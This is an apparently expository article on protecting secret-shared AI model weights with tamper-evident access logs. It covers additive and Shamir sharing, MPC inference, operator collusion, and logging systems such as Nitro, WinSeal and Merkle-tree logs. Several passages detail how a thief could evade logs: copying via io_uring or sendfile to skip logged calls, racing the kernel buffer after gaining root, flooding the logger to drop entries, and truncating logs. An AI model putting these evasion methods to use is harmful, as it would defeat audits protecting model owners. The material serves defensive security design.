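# Tamper-evident access logs for servers that hold secret-shared model weights

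## Secret-shared weights and what an access log has to prove

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for dividing data among several holders so that none can read it alone. An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The model's owner can split them into pieces called shares and give each share to a server run by a different organisation. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run, alter or sell the model, which someone with too few shares cannot do.

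The servers can still run the model together using secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets them answer queries while the weights stay in pieces. The arrangement depends on the organisations keeping their shares apart. If they don't, the computation leaves no trace of it, but an access log, which records who read each share and when, could. Such a log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect any later change, deletion or reordering of its entries, even if the log can't prevent them.

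### How a weight becomes two shares

Suppose one weight is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. The model owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and sends it to one server. The other server receives 37 − 81 = −44, which is 56 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 137, which is 37 modulo 100.

The holder of 81 has learned nothing about the weight. A partner share of 19 would make the weight 0, a partner share of 20 would make it 1, and so on through all hundred possibilities, each equally likely, so more computing power does not help.

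This is additive secret sharing. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, define it in the same way for any number of servers and any modulus: the shares are random numbers whose sum equals the secret modulo q. Real weights are fractions, so a system first has to turn them into whole numbers. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, multiply each value by a power of two, round it to the nearest integer and then work modulo 2ⁿ. With 64-bit share values, every weight costs each server 8 bytes, whatever precision the model used before. For a model with a trillion weights, each share therefore takes about 8 terabytes, while the same model stored openly at 16 bits per weight takes 2. (An owner can shrink one of two additive shares to a short random seed from which the server regenerates the rest. The figures here assume that both servers store their shares in full.)

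Additive sharing needs every share to reconstruct the secret, so losing one server can destroy the model. Other schemes set a lower threshold, the number of shares needed for reconstruction. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the standard example, Shamir's scheme, in which the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t and any t+1 shares recover it. With t = 1 the polynomial is a straight line. To share 37 among three servers, the owner could choose the line 37 + 20x, work modulo the prime 101, and hand out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 77 and 97. Any two of those points determine the line and its value at zero, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. The model now survives the loss of one server, but a thief can reconstruct it from any two of the three.

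### Computing without seeing the weights

The two servers can add secrets without sending each other anything. Suppose they also hold shares of a second secret, 12, split as 30 and 82. The first server adds 81 and 30 and keeps 11, and the second adds 56 and 82 and keeps 38. Adding 11 and 38 gives 49, the sum of the two secrets.

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying weights by inputs, and multiplying secret-shared values requires the servers to communicate. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three servers and splits each secret into three random pieces, of which each server holds two. The product of two secrets expands into nine products of pieces. Each server computes three of them from the pieces it holds, and together the servers cover all nine. Each server then adds a random mask to its subtotal, with the three masks summing to zero, and passes the result to a neighbour.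 Every server then holds two of the three pieces of the product. Each server stores two 64-bit pieces per weight, or 16 bytes, which comes to 16 terabytes for a trillion weights.

With only two servers, neither holds enough pieces to do this. Instead, they use up random numbers prepared in advance and exchange masked values, each a secret plus a random number used once. Ma and colleagues forbid reusing a mask because two values under the same mask would reveal their difference. At the end, each server sends the client its share of the answer, and the client adds the shares. The client has split its query in the same way, so neither the query nor the weights have existed in one piece on any server.

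Some two-server systems do not hide the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the model as public by default and protect only the client's data. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 published systems and counted 49 that protect both the input and the model.

No system that runs a model on secret shares comes near a trillion parameters. Dong and colleagues needed around five minutes to generate one token, roughly a word, with a model of 7 billion parameters. Three years later, Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion, and they project that a model of 70 billion would take minutes to hours per token. *From Models to Services* (2026) also puts the latency of these methods orders of magnitude above that of ordinary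 inference. An owner can split a model of any size for storage today, but serving a frontier model from shares is still only a projection. The logging problem is the same whether the shares are only stored or also used for serving, because it concerns the stored shares.

### The non-collusion assumption

The example from here on is a model owner that has split its weights additively between operator A and operator B, two organisations that each run a server holding one share. A thief who wants the model needs both shares. Bringing them together is called pooling, and the non-collusion assumption is that the operators will not do it.

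Every guarantee in the previous paragraphs depends on that assumption, and cryptographers build it into their definitions of security. Of the 62 systems in the audit by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol correctly but may try to learn what they can from the data they see. Some protocols are stronger. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) evaluate decision trees on two servers so that a client can detect a server that returns a wrong result, and neither server learns the tree even if it cheats. Their verification mechanism still covers only a single malicious server. To guard against both being malicious, they suggest hiring organisationally independent cloud providers such as AWS and Azure, which makes collusion "unlikely in practice". The owner cannot check that judgment about the companies from the protocol's output.

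The owner could avoid trusting A and B by running one of the servers itself. In Seo and colleagues' system, each organisation that contributes a model also acts as a computing party. Their additive scheme holds as long as one party stays honest, so nobody can reconstruct a contributor's model without that contributor. This is probably better protection than any log for an owner who can keep a server online for every query, and the log matters to owners who have others run all the servers.

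Checks on the computation cannot detect pooling, because copying a share leaves the computation correct. If someone at A copies 81, the server still holds 81, it sends B the same next message, and the client receives the same answer. The thief adds 81 and 56 once, on his own machine, and never needs either operator again. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) note that in distributed cryptography generally, other participants can detect and punish active misbehaviour, whereas a leak of information is "often impossible to detect".

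Cryptographers have tried to make the leak itself produce evidence. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, start from a similar case, in which a collector advertises online for the shares of someone's data and promises the servers money and immunity. They propose shares that the owner can trace to the server that leaked them, an approach that Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) develop further in *Traceable Secret Sharing*. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study protocols in which a colluder can publish a cryptographic proof against its partners. Bormet and colleagues go further by making any illegal reconstruction produce such a proof, as long as there is no large coalition of parties who trust each other.

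These schemes help more against a market in shares than in the example. Tracing starts from leaked shares, which a careful thief has no reason to show anyone. Informing requires an accomplice who gains by it, and an intruder who copied both shares on his own has none.

*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a penalty deters a group from selling a decryption capability. The paper covers encrypted queues of blockchain transactions, so its result applies to weights only by analogy. If the stolen capability keeps working, the penalty has to cover everything it will ever earn. For a steady value v per period and a discount factor δ, that is v/(1−δ), or ten periods' worth of value when δ is 0.9. This is the expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the culprit, so the fine would have to reach 200 periods' worth if the chance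 is one in twenty, or 20 periods' worth if it is one in two. The model also assumes that a leak becomes public and ends the culprits' role in the system. Neither is true of pooled weights, so the formula, if anything, understates the penalty needed. A log can help by raising the chance of detection, provided that it holds the right entries.

### Three properties of a log

The owner in the example wants to know whether anyone has read A's or B's share without good reason. The owner can learn this from a log only if the log has three properties.

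- **Entries are unaltered.** If the log recorded a read by an administrator's personal account, nobody has since rewritten the entry to name the inference service.
- **The log only grows.** Nobody has removed last Tuesday's entries or cut the end off the log and started again from an earlier point.
- **The log is complete.** Every read that took place has an entry.

Cryptography can show that a log's entries are unaltered and that the log has only been appended to. A short mathematical fingerprint of the existing records, stored where the attacker cannot reach it, exposes any later edit or removal. The fingerprint cannot show that the log is complete, because completeness depends on whether every event was recorded. If a read never became an entry, the fingerprints still match and each version still extends the one before.

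A read is logged only if it passes through the capture point, the place in the system where software detects reads and records them. That might be the inference application, the operating system, the storage service or something beneath them. A read that bypasses the capture point leaves no entry, and no later analysis of the log can recover it. The operators' claim to keep "tamper-evident logs" therefore covers only two of the three properties, and the owner should also ask where reads are captured.

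### Three adversaries

The log's value also depends on whom it is meant to catch. An outside intruder starts with no rights on the server. He may steal a password or exploit a flaw, and his first steps tend to use the same paths as ordinary users, where the capture points are. Once he controls the machine, he will want to erase those early entries, so protecting existing entries is very useful against him.

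A rogue administrator already has legitimate rights. She may be able to switch off logging or read the disk by a route the log does not cover, so the log's main weakness against her is that it may be incomplete. But her employer is on the owner's side, and other staff can withhold rights from her and keep the logs out of her control.

The attacker may also be the operator itself, acting as an institution. It owns the hardware, employs the administrators, chooses the capture points and stores the log. If its management decides to pool shares, its staff can leave the entry out without breaking any rule of the system. The non-collusion assumption is about this party, so a log under its sole control is only its own account of what it did. Schemes that grade weight security by the strength of the attacker make finer distinctions, but most of what follows depends on which of these three attackers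 the owner has in mind.

The thief can mix methods, for instance by breaking into A from outside and bribing an administrator at B, but he has to succeed twice, which favours the owner. If A's log exposes a suspicious read before the thief gets to B, the owner can split the weights again, for example 37 into 15 and 22. The stolen 81 combined with B's new 22 gives 3, which is useless. This works only if B erases its old 56, including every backup, and only if the thief has not already combined the old shares to recover the weight. If the owner never re-splits, the two thefts can be months apart, and the relevant entries may be in different years of the two logs.

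### Access and use

Even a log with all three properties records access to the share but not how it is used. To answer queries, A's server has to load its share from storage into memory. The log accurately records that the inference service read the whole share, about 8 terabytes, at 02:10, and this read is legitimate. Once the share is in memory, the operator can send a copy elsewhere without touching the storage again, so the log entry is the same whether or not the share is copied. Encrypting the share on disk does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt it to compute.

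Network records only partly close the gap, because a share sent from A to B could resemble ordinary protocol traffic. Sending 8 terabytes over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes nearly two hours, which ought to stand out, but MPC servers already exchange a great deal of data. Das and colleagues project gigabytes of traffic for each pass through a 70-billion-parameter model and terabytes for the one-time setup. The decision-tree protocol of Li and Zhang needs no communication between the servers, so any large transfer between them would be suspicious, but nobody has shown that a large language model can be run this way.

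A log can still expose a read that the service did not need. A server that loads its share once per restart produces few entries, so an owner who knows when the restarts happened can spot an extra load, an unfamiliar account or a read at an odd hour. This helps against an intruder or an administrator, who usually has to make a separate read. The operator as an institution does not need one, because it can copy the share during the first legitimate load. It can also copy the share when it arrives from the owner, before any log of reads has begun.

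## Recording reads on the share server and sealing the entries

On Linux, which most servers run, a program must request data from a disk through the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. These requests are called system calls. To read a share, a program calls `openat` with the file's name, receives a small number (the file descriptor), and then calls `read` with that number until it has the data. The inference service, a backup tool and a thief's copy command all read shares this way. The kernel is therefore a better place to record reads than the inference application, which can record only its own.

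### From a system call to a stored entry

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao et al., 2020) describes the usual path of a log entry. A program makes a system call and the kernel carries it out. A filter in the kernel compares the call with the operator's logging rules, and if a rule matches, the kernel writes an entry into a buffer in its own memory. The logger, an ordinary program outside the kernel, collects entries from the buffer and writes them to disk. Linux's standard logger, auditd, can also forward each entry to another machine, out of reach of someone who takes over the server.

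In some systems, the kernel computes an integrity tag for an entry before putting it in the buffer. The tag is a short number derived from the entry and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Nitro. It is built on eBPF, a Linux facility that checks small programs for safety and then runs them inside the kernel. Nitro attaches these programs to 68 system calls, and operators can use it without rebuilding the kernel.

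For an owner who wants to know about reads of a share, an entry should hold at least the following.

| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | login account "backup", acting as administrator | Several people may act as administrator, so the account that originally logged in matters |
| Process | process 4127, with the program's path | Separates the inference service from a copy command under the same account |
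| Share | the file's internal number on the disk and the version of the share | A renamed file has a new path but the same contents |
| Byte range | offset 0, length 8 terabytes | Separates a full load from a partial read |
| Time | 03:40:07 | Allows comparison with the server's restarts |
| Sequence number | 3 | Exposes a missing entry between 2 and 4 |

A `read` call carries a descriptor, a memory address and a byte count, but not a file name, so the auditor has to find the earlier `openat` entry to learn that descriptor 5 was the share. A program can also map a file into memory and read it without further system calls. The log then records the mapping but not which parts the program read.

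Nitro's list of logged calls includes `openat`, the usual variants of `read`, and the mapping call. It omits `sendfile` and `copy_file_range`, which let a program copy a file without calling `read`, although the program still has to open the file. It also omits the calls of io_uring, a newer interface through which a program can both open and read files. On a server with exactly this list, a thief could use io_uring to copy the share without leaving an `openat` or `read` entry. An operator can close this gap by adding calls to the list, but the owner would have to know to ask for them.

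### Rare, large reads

A share server reads its share only when it restarts, so it can log every read, though doing so would overload most servers. One `read` call moves at most about 2 gigabytes, so loading 8 terabytes takes at least 3,700 calls. A program that reads one mebibyte at a time makes about 7.6 million. On a mail-server benchmark, Zhao and colleagues measured an average entry of 850 bytes for auditd and 24 bytes for Nitro. At those sizes, the 7.6 million calls would add 6.5 gigabytes to the log at each restart with auditd, or 183 megabytes with Nitro, which is small compared with the share.

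The operator can record far less by logging only when the file is opened. Linux's own file-watch rules work this way and ignore the reads that follow. The log then omits the byte range of each read, but it has only about one entry per restart, so an auditor can check it by hand for extra loads and unfamiliar programs. Copying the share in small portions does not help a thief, because the service always loads the whole file and a hundred extra opens look more suspicious than one.

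A log that covers only the share file would miss how an intruder got in. To record that, the server must also log program starts, logins and network connections, and it may exchange MPC messages all day. The single entry about the share then sits in the same buffer as thousands of others.

### The gap between a read and its entry

The kernel continues running without waiting for an event to reach the log. Paccagnella and colleagues found that an event takes 25 to 250 milliseconds to get from the system call to the log, and that its entry lies unprotected in the kernel's buffer during this time. An intruder who gains root, the administrator account with full control of the machine, can remove the entry before the logger collects it. They demonstrated this with a flaw that let them run commands remotely, a second flaw that gave them root, and their own tool for intercepting entries in the buffer.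 The attack generates 176 log events. Earlier secure loggers protected an entry only once it had reached the log, and the attack broke all of them, according to *Faster Yet Safer* by Hoang, Wu and Yuan.

An attacker could realistically gain root and kill the logger before it processes the entries that record the attack. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tried working exploits for 15 recent Linux flaws and timed the three fastest, which took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to gain root and kill the logger. On a busy machine, auditd and a similar tool, sysdig, had backlogs of one to ten seconds. A faster research logger, eAudit, kept its backlog to about 75 milliseconds, still several times longer than those exploits took.

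eAudit did much worse when the machine was idle, with a median delay of 7 seconds and some delays close to 100. eAudit gives each processor core its own store of entries, which only that core empties, so an idle core can hold an entry indefinitely. This matters for a share server because a server that only stores a share, or waits between queries, is idle most of the time. Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, lets any core empty another's store and adds a helper program that wakes every 2 milliseconds. WinSeal then forwards the entries to a remote server that only accepts additions. Nine in ten of its delays stayed under 5 milliseconds, whether the machine was busy or idle.

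The gap is too short to hide the copying. Even at 10 gigabytes per second, reading an 8-terabyte share takes more than 13 minutes, and the entry recording that the share was opened leaves the buffer long before the read finishes. But the thief can use the gap to hide the evidence of how he became root.

Entries also disappear without any attacker. When calls arrive faster than the logger can collect the entries, the buffer fills up and the system drops some. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, who built eAudit, found that the common audit tools lose most events under sustained load and slow the workload down by a factor of two to eight. Mishra and Sekar point out that a thief with an ordinary account can cause this loss deliberately by flooding the system with calls. If the kernel numbers each event as it captures it, the auditor can detect dropped entries from gaps in the sequence, but there are no gaps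 if the logger numbers only the entries it collects.

### Chaining the entries

Suppose the log on operator A's server has four entries:

1. 02:10, the inference service opens the share after a restart.
2. 02:31, the inference service connects to operator B's server.
3. 03:40, the account "backup" opens the share.
4. 05:50, the account "backup" starts an unfamiliar program.

A thief has stolen the backup account's password. He spent two hours sending the share to his own machine, and the program he started at 05:50 used a kernel flaw to give him root access. Now he wants to remove entries 3 and 4.

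The oldest defence is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same number. The server hashes entry 1 to get link 1, then hashes link 1 together with entry 2 to get link 2, and so on. If the thief changes "backup" to the inference service in entry 3, link 3 no longer matches, and if he corrects link 3, link 4 no longer matches.

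But he can correct link 4 as well. The hash function is public and all its inputs are in the file, so he can rebuild the chain from entry 3 onwards in well under a second. His change can be detected only if someone else already holds a copy of link 3 or link 4. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) applies this idea to smart devices with unreliable connections. Each device sends an outside notary the hashes of its entries and a value from its chain. The chain value exposes changes to entries that the device had written but not yet sent. The notary arranges the hashes in a tree similar to the Merkle trees in the next section.

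### A key that the server erases

The alternative is to give the server a secret that it does not retain. Mishra and Sekar credit Bellare and Yee with working out the principle, and Schneier and Kelsey combined it with a hash chain in the late 1990s.

The auditor and the server start with the same secret key, K1. The server uses K1 to compute the tag of entry 1, derives K2 by hashing K1, and erases K1. It tags entry 2 with K2, derives K3 and erases K2. After entry 4 its memory contains K5 and none of the earlier keys.

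When the thief becomes root at 05:50, he finds only K5. To forge a tag for a rewritten entry 3, he needs K3, which he cannot recover from K5 because hashing is one-way. The auditor, who has kept K1 on another machine, derives K2, K3 and K4 from it and checks every tag. This property, called forward integrity, means that an intruder can forge entries from the moment he takes over, but not earlier ones.

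KennyLoggings, the defence that Paccagnella and colleagues propose against their own attack, computes each entry's tag inside the kernel as it creates the entry, before the entry enters the buffer. A thief who wins the race can still delete an entry from the buffer, but the later tags will no longer match the auditor's keys. Tagging adds 340 nanoseconds per event. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an overall slowdown of 8 to 11% for programs that generate many log entries, and a `read` call that fetches a single byte takes 20 to 48% longer. The relative slowdown is much smaller when loading a share, because each call moves far more data. For the 7.6 million calls above, tagging would add less than three seconds to a load that takes many minutes.

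The scheme depends on the server erasing old keys, but a compiler may remove an instruction that clears memory if the program never uses that memory again. Mishra and Sekar therefore clear their keys with a function that compilers must leave in place, and they lock the keys into main memory so that Linux never writes them to disk. Linux still occasionally moves a locked page without clearing the old location, and compiled code can leave stray copies of a key in working memory, but Mishra and Sekar consider neither leak serious.

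Operators may already have a simpler form of log sealing. The journal in systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, can optionally seal its entries with a key that changes every 15 minutes by default, rather than after every entry. An intruder who becomes root can therefore rewrite, undetected, whatever the journal has recorded since the last key change, and the fastest exploits take 8 milliseconds. The interval is adjustable, so an owner who hears that an operator has "sealed logs" should ask how long it is.

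### Deleting the newest entries

If each entry carries its own tag, the thief in the example can, without rewriting anything, delete entries 3 and 4 along with their tags and switch off the logger. The remaining log ends at 02:31, and both of its tags are correct. A log that suddenly stopped would look suspicious on a busy web server, but a share server may go for hours without an entry, so a log that ends early looks normal.

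One remedy is to keep a running total of the tags instead of the tags themselves. Suppose for simplicity that tags have two digits, the total wraps around at 100, and the four tags are 64, 9, 83 and 31. The running total is 64 after entry 1, then 73, then 56 (from 156), then 87. The server keeps only the latest total, so the thief finds 87. To pass off a log that ends after entry 2, he needs 73, which he could get by subtracting 31 and 83 from 87. But he doesn't know those two tags and can't compute them without K3 and K4.

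QuickLog2, Hoang and colleagues' system, works on this principle. It saves storage, but the auditor learns only that the log is wrong somewhere, which is little use for an investigation. Saving a total periodically would narrow this down but bring back the original problem. If the log file contains 73, the total after entry 2, the thief can delete entries 3 and 4 and restore 73 as the current total.

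Nitro occasionally saves totals but encrypts them first. In the example, the server would add a secret number, say 45, to 73 and store the last two digits of the sum, 18. It derives the 45 from a secret that it then erases, as it does with the keys. The thief sees 18 and cannot recover 73. The auditor has the starting secret and can derive the 45 again. The auditor compares the saved totals with recomputed ones, finds the last point where they agree, and can trust everything before it.

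Forwarding also limits the damage. If the server sends the owner a numbered entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, the thief can delete only what the server recorded since the last one. The owner will notice when the messages stop, whether the thief stopped them or the logger crashed. Sending these entries adds almost no load to a share server.

### Nitro's guarantee and its tests

Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as a game and call it forward authenticity. It is a more exact version of forward integrity.

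In the security test, an attacker chooses a series of log entries, and the system tags them honestly. The attacker then receives everything an intruder could find on the server: the current key, the current secret state, the final total, and the encrypted total after every entry. He submits a log and a total, and wins if the log changes or omits any original entry and still passes the auditor's check. Adding false entries at the end does not count, because someone who holds the current key can always do that. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with more than a negligible probability. KennyLoggings fails the test because an attacker can always win by cutting off the end of the log and restoring an old tag.

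Nitro's construction is short. From its current secret state S it derives three numbers with a keyed function F:

- F(S, 0), the next state;
- F(S, 1), the next key;
- F(S, 2), the mask that hides a saved total.

Each new total is the old total combined with the new entry's tag. Nitro combines them with exclusive-or, a bit-by-bit operation, instead of the addition used in the example above, though Zhao and colleagues note that modular addition would also work. They prove that an attacker can win only by breaking F or the tagging function, or by guessing the total. With 64-bit totals, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 18 billion billion. Nitro keeps a separate total for each processor core so that cores don't have to wait for each other, which multiplies the attacker's chances by the number of cores, 36 on the researchers' test machine.

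The researchers ran Nitro in virtual machines on a large AMD server and repeated each test 30 times. Nitro outperformed earlier loggers by 10 to 25 times in tests designed to overload the system and by 2 to 10 times with ordinary software such as a browser and a web server. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored, and it often crashed the test systems under repeated heavy load. The researchers also staged two known attacks, including the race that Paccagnella and colleagues found, and deleted or altered log entries. Nitro detected the tampering in every run and correctly identified the entries still intact.

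The most important measure for an access log is how many entries it lost. The table gives the lowest and highest loss across seven overload tests with 16 threads.

| System | Protects entries with tags | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tagging added | yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | no | 0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The range of 31% to 98% comes from QuickLog2 alone, though Zhao and colleagues attribute it to "other logging systems" in general. QuickLog2 lost over 90% of entries in every test except compiling the Linux kernel. They did not run KennyLoggings, assuming it would do no better because QuickLog2 had outperformed it before. They had little reason to make QuickLog2 look bad, as Hoang helped design both it and their own system. QuickLog2 seems to lose entries because it builds on auditd, which discards them under load.

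Mishra and Sekar independently found the same weakness, which appeared as a slowdown in their tests. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 slowed their benchmarks by 500% or more on one core and by about 3,000% on eight, while the original papers had reported about 10%. Mishra and Sekar could reproduce the original figures only with much lighter workloads, such as a database test that generated 4,000 events per second.

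Loading a share at 10 gigabytes per second in one-mebibyte pieces generates fewer than 10,000 events per second, which is far less load than these tests put on a logger. The overload figures matter for a server that also logs its MPC traffic, or one that a thief floods with events.

To save work, Nitro leaves entries in the kernel for up to about a second, on the reasoning that their tags already protect them. Mishra and Sekar object that this delay is a thousand times longer than WinSeal's, and that a thief who only wants to hide what he did can delete every entry still there. The auditor will know that entries are missing but not what they contained. But Nitro has a lower overhead, 6% against WinSeal's 15%.

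Lost entries can also make an honest but overloaded server fail its audit. Nitro tags each entry before buffering it, so an entry later dropped from the buffer still counts towards the total. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 have the same problem because they move to the next key with each entry, so one lost entry makes every later check fail. WinSeal picks the key by the entry's sequence number, so the auditor can still verify the entries before and after a gap, then decide whether the gap is suspicious. WinSeal's approach seems better for a log that a model owner will use to accuse an operator.

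Nitro-R, a lighter version of Nitro, drops an entry if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. It removed 88% of entries in the overload tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full Nitro where integrity matters more. A share server is such a case because successive `read` calls on one file can look identical, and their number is the evidence of how much a program copied.

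### Moving entries out of the kernel's reach

Tags expose a deletion but do not prevent it. Other designs use hardware to store entries where even root cannot change them. In *HARDLOG* (2022), Ahmad, Lee and Peinado attach a separate audit device to the server. The kernel carries out a rare, security-critical event only after its entry is stored on the device. Entries for all other events arrive within 15 milliseconds. Opening a share would fit the critical category well because it happens about once per restart and the short wait would add little to the loading time that follows.

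According to Mishra and Sekar, OmniLog needs no separate device. It interrupts every logged system call to copy the entry into memory that the processor shields from the operating system, which adds a lot of overhead when there are many events. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) avoids the interruptions by leaving entries in ordinary buffers and withdrawing the operating system's access to them before a fixed deadline. In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) also use the processor's protected memory, but to seal the log rather than store it. Mishra and Sekar point out that entries in CUSTOS reach the protected memory only after a delay, so an attacker could still alter them first.

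Mishra and Sekar compared the overheads of WinSeal, OmniLog and HardLog as percentages of auditd's overhead. WinSeal came to 3.3%, OmniLog to 10% and HardLog to 56%. They didn't have the hardware for OmniLog and HardLog, so they took those two figures from the published papers, which used different workloads, and the comparison is only a rough guide. The stronger argument against the hardware designs is that they require special equipment and, in HardLog's case, a modified kernel. An operator that runs a handful of share servers could probably accept both requirements.

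### Before and after the takeover

Forward integrity protects the entries the server made before the intruder gained root. After that, he can stop the logger, read the share without leaving an entry, or use the current key to write false entries with valid tags. Mishra and Sekar state that no feasible method protects anything on the machine from an attacker with root access, and they aim only to keep him from deleting, inserting or changing earlier entries.

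The thief in the example made the mistake of copying the share before running his exploit. Had he started the exploit at 03:40 and opened the share afterwards, the log would hold a trustworthy record of the unfamiliar program but nothing trustworthy about the share. Sealing the log therefore protects the traces of a break-in much better than it protects the record of the read. If A's log shows an attack or fails its check, the owner can assume that A's share was stolen and split the weights again without knowing what the thief did. That works only if someone recognises the program start as an attack, because otherwise the log passes every check.

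The guarantee also depends on Mishra and Sekar's assumption that no attacker has root when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards, while the first keys are in memory. That assumption is reasonable for an outside intruder, but an administrator who has root from the start can copy K1 before the server erases it and use it to rewrite every entry in the log.

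## Append-only Merkle logs and outside witnesses

Erasing keys does not constrain an operator that plans to pool its share, because the operator controls the server from the first day. To check such an operator, the owner needs a log that exposes tampering even if the operator has always been dishonest.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for an untrusted logger, the machine that stores and signs the log. The clients, which produce the events, have to be honest only while they submit an event. Auditors check what the logger signs, and at least one of them must be honest.

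In the example, operator A's log server is the logger, the capture point on its share server is the client, and the owner is the auditor. These roles don't fit perfectly, because A also controls the capture point. But once the capture point has submitted an entry and the owner has checked it, A cannot change or hide that entry undetected, even if all of A's staff later collude.

### Seven entries in a tree

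Suppose A's log has one entry for each time a program opened the share in June. A real log would give each entry a 32-byte hash, but this example uses two-digit hashes for simplicity.

| Entry | Time | Who opened the share | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June, 02:10 | inference service, after a restart | 14 |
| 2 | 9 June, 02:05 | inference service, after a restart | 52 |
| 3 | 11 June, 03:40 | account "backup" | 37 |
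| 4 | 16 June, 02:12 | inference service, after a restart | 81 |
| 5 | 23 June, 02:08 | inference service, after a restart | 26 |
| 6 | 27 June, 14:20 | an engineer's account | 63 |
| 7 | 30 June, 02:11 | inference service, after a restart | 45 |

A Merkle tree combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one hash remains. The toy rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the products and keep the last two digits. Entry 7's hash has no partner, so it joins the tree one level up.

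| Entries covered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 × 14 + 7 × 52 = 406 | 06 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 × 37 + 7 × 81 = 678 | 78 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 × 26 + 7 × 63 = 519 | 19 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 × 06 + 7 × 78 = 564 | 64 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 × 19 + 7 × 45 = 372 | 72 |
| 1 to 7 | 3 × 64 + 7 × 72 = 696 | 96 |

A signs a checkpoint, which is a short statement that its log has seven entries and a top hash of 96. On 16 June, when the log had four entries, A signed a checkpoint with a top hash of 64.

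The owner wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. A sends the entry with an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes 81, 06 and 72. The owner hashes the entry and gets 37, combines 37 with 81 to get 78, combines 06 with 78 to get 64, and combines 64 with 72 to get 96, which matches the checkpoint. If A had rewritten the entry to name the inference service, its hash would be different, say 55, and the same steps would give 32, 42 and finally 30, which A never signed.

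A consistency proof shows that the seven-entry log only adds to the four-entry log. The owner has kept the top hash 64 from 16 June. A sends one hash, 72, and the owner combines 64 with 72 to get 96. The owner has now confirmed that the first four entries are unchanged without seeing any of them.

The proof is this short because four entries fill a complete branch of the tree. Crosby and Wallach's example goes from three entries to seven, for which A would have to send four hashes (37, 81, 06 and 72). The owner can combine 06 with 37 to rebuild 77, the top hash at size three, and use all four to rebuild the new top hash.

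The toy rule is easy to cheat. A forger who needs a number that combines with 64 to give the false top hash 30 can find 34 with a little arithmetic. He has then found two different pairs, 42 with 72 and 64 with 34, that have the same hash. Nobody knows how to find such pairs for the hash functions that real logs use, and all the proofs depend on that.

### Proof size and speed

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries has about 20 hashes and takes 640 bytes. For a billion entries it takes 960 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, the proof for a random event took about 3,100 bytes, more than the hashes alone would take, probably because their prototype also stored searchable labels in the tree. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average,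 or 800 megabytes, because the auditor has to go through every entry between the event and the latest commitment.

A log with one entry per restart is short enough for A to send the owner all of it. The tree becomes useful if A records every `read` call, which adds millions of entries at each restart. The tree also lets an outsider check that the log has only been appended to, without receiving the entries.

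On one core of a 2007 desktop computer, the prototype added 1,750 events per second. Signing a checkpoint after every event took 83% of the time, and moving the signing to other machines raised the rate to 10,500. Even that rate is barely enough to keep up with the `read` calls of a loading share, so A's log server should sign one checkpoint for many entries, which Crosby and Wallach also suggest. The prototype produced at least 10,000 consistency proofs per second for recent events, but only 30 inclusion proofs per second when the events were scattered through the whole log.

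They also considered auditing only a random sample of checkpoints, since this will eventually catch a logger that tampers regularly. Sampling is less suitable for a share server, where a thief may need to hide only one read. If the owner checks one checkpoint in ten, the thief has a 90% chance of escaping detection. Checking every checkpoint takes so little work that the owner has no reason to sample.

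The searchable labels could help an owner with a very long log. Suppose the capture point flags every open by an account other than the inference service, which in June means entries 3 and 6. Every combined hash above a flagged entry also carries the flag. When the owner asks for the flagged entries, A has to show that each branch it leaves out is unflagged, so it cannot omit a flagged entry undetected. Standard logs lack this feature. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, from an open-source community that builds such logs, warns that a log cannot prove that a search returned every matching entry, so anyone checking the contents has to download all the entries.

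### Split views

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. An authority that issues a certificate to an impostor lets the impostor pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that anyone can audit and check for suspect certificates.

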